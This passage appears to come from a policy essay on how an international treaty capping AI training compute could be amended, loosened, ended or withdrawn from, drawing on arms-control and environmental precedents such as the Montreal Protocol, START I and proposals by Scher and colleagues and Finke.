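Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect for everyone once the council agreed. This procedure would be quicker than the chemical and ozone procedures, which involve all members. It might also keep countries such as France or India from joining, since two foreign governments could change their obligations without asking them.

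Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. Under the rule, neither Washington nor Beijing could raise the ceiling alone. But either could also refuse to lower it, and an unchanged ceiling becomes less restrictive as methods improve. At *g* = 6, vetoing every change for a year would have the same effect as raising the ceiling sixfold.

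The parties could solve this by having the ceiling fall on a schedule unless every council member agreed to stop it. One member's veto would then keep the reduction on schedule. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision. If a party reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the provision in 2025, and sanctions returned despite opposition from Russia and China, which joined Iran in calling the move unlawful.

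### Objections to delegating the power

Governments rarely let an international official decide how much of a militarily important technology they may have. American law adds a further difficulty. When Congress passed the law that carries out the Montreal Protocol, it accepted future adjustments in advance. But in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce other decisions by the protocol's members, partly because enforcing them would have meant that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body. Senators might be willing to approve a fixed formula for lowering a compute ceiling, since they could see the resulting limits in advance, but they would be less likely to approve an open-ended power to change the ceiling.

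A revised limit also has to be enforced on the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement based on devices in AI chips that enforce rules about their use. The parties could update the software on those devices, but a country with its own chip industry could respond to a stricter rule by making chips without them. Under the proposal, governments would therefore continuously renegotiate which chips and clusters may go without the devices. They could also loosen the limits, for instance if oversight worked better than expected.

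The pressure would mostly be to loosen limits. The United States raised its limits on exports of fast computers nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, largely at the urging of manufacturers, and France and Germany have sought a higher threshold in the EU's AI law. Companies can also seek exemptions without changing the limit itself. The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but American strawberry growers kept using it for about another decade under "critical use" exemptions. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but its exemptions could apply even to that training. Medical researchers would have a strong case for an exemption, but inspectors would have to check that the resulting models could not do anything else.

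### When an AI agreement should end

If the danger from AI diminished, the parties would need to know when to lift the limits. Finke surveyed how nine treaties end, including START I, the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None specifies conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and ends. They mostly regulate how a state may withdraw before then.

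Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty, and North Korea used the one in the NPT, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal. Even without such a clause, general treaty law allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. If an AI agreement provided for rapid algorithmic progress, a party would find it hard to claim later that such progress was unforeseen.

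Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that violators would mainly suffer reputational damage. He rates possible conditions for relaxing the cap on whether they reflect the real level of risk, whether the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether similar conditions have worked before. The table shows five of his ratings.

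| Condition for relaxing the cap | Reflects the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

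Tying a treaty's limits to progress in safety would come closest to the reason for the agreement, but it is hard to write a test for such progress. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. No one found a method that worked on all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have done so too early.

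Counting incidents is easier, but a group that wanted the limits to stay could cause incidents deliberately, and a lack of incidents under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, and the parties would set up an expert organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

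The approach follows the Vienna Convention, except that binding limits would apply while the experts worked. They would have time to see how safety research developed under the cap. But an extension also needs consent, so a party that wanted to resume development could reject every set of conditions and let the agreement expire. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the next phase. This would make it harder for one party to block an extension, but that party might then withdraw. Gan's model of a pause suggests that five years may also be too long if companies keep adding chips.

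Under Finke's plan, a party could withdraw on four months' notice. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the rival was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites. If no outside country could build advanced AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

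Scher and colleagues want their proposed treaty to be hard to leave. Their draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, as the Outer Space Treaty does, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During those months the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or let inspectors disable them. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with measures up to military attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond existing withdrawal clauses. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to surrender its chips under a treaty it was leaving.

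### What has worked between military rivals

No arms treaty between Washington and Moscow allowed a majority vote or an outside official to lower a limit without both governments' consent. The commissions set up under the treaties settled technical details while relations were tolerable, but they could do little once one side suspected serious cheating. Clauses on future weapons made new technology a subject of negotiation but did not lead to a new limit that took effect.

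The treaties that allow a change to bind a dissenting government have many members. The Montreal Protocol has the best record, but it regulates commercial chemicals with little military value. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are a closer precedent because the United States, Russia and China all accept the procedure for changing them. But adding the Novichoks to the schedules did not require any government to give up a weapon it admitted having or openly valued, whereas lowering a compute ceiling would require both leading powers to give up something they value.

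Scheduled cuts have a better record between rivals. START I divided its reductions into three phases over seven years, and both sides completed them even though the Soviet Union had broken up. Each government knew at signing what it would have to give up and when. The negotiators could choose final numbers because a warhead would have about the same military value in 2001 as in 1991. With a schedule of AI limits, governments could be just as certain about the ceiling, but they would not know how capable the models under it would be.
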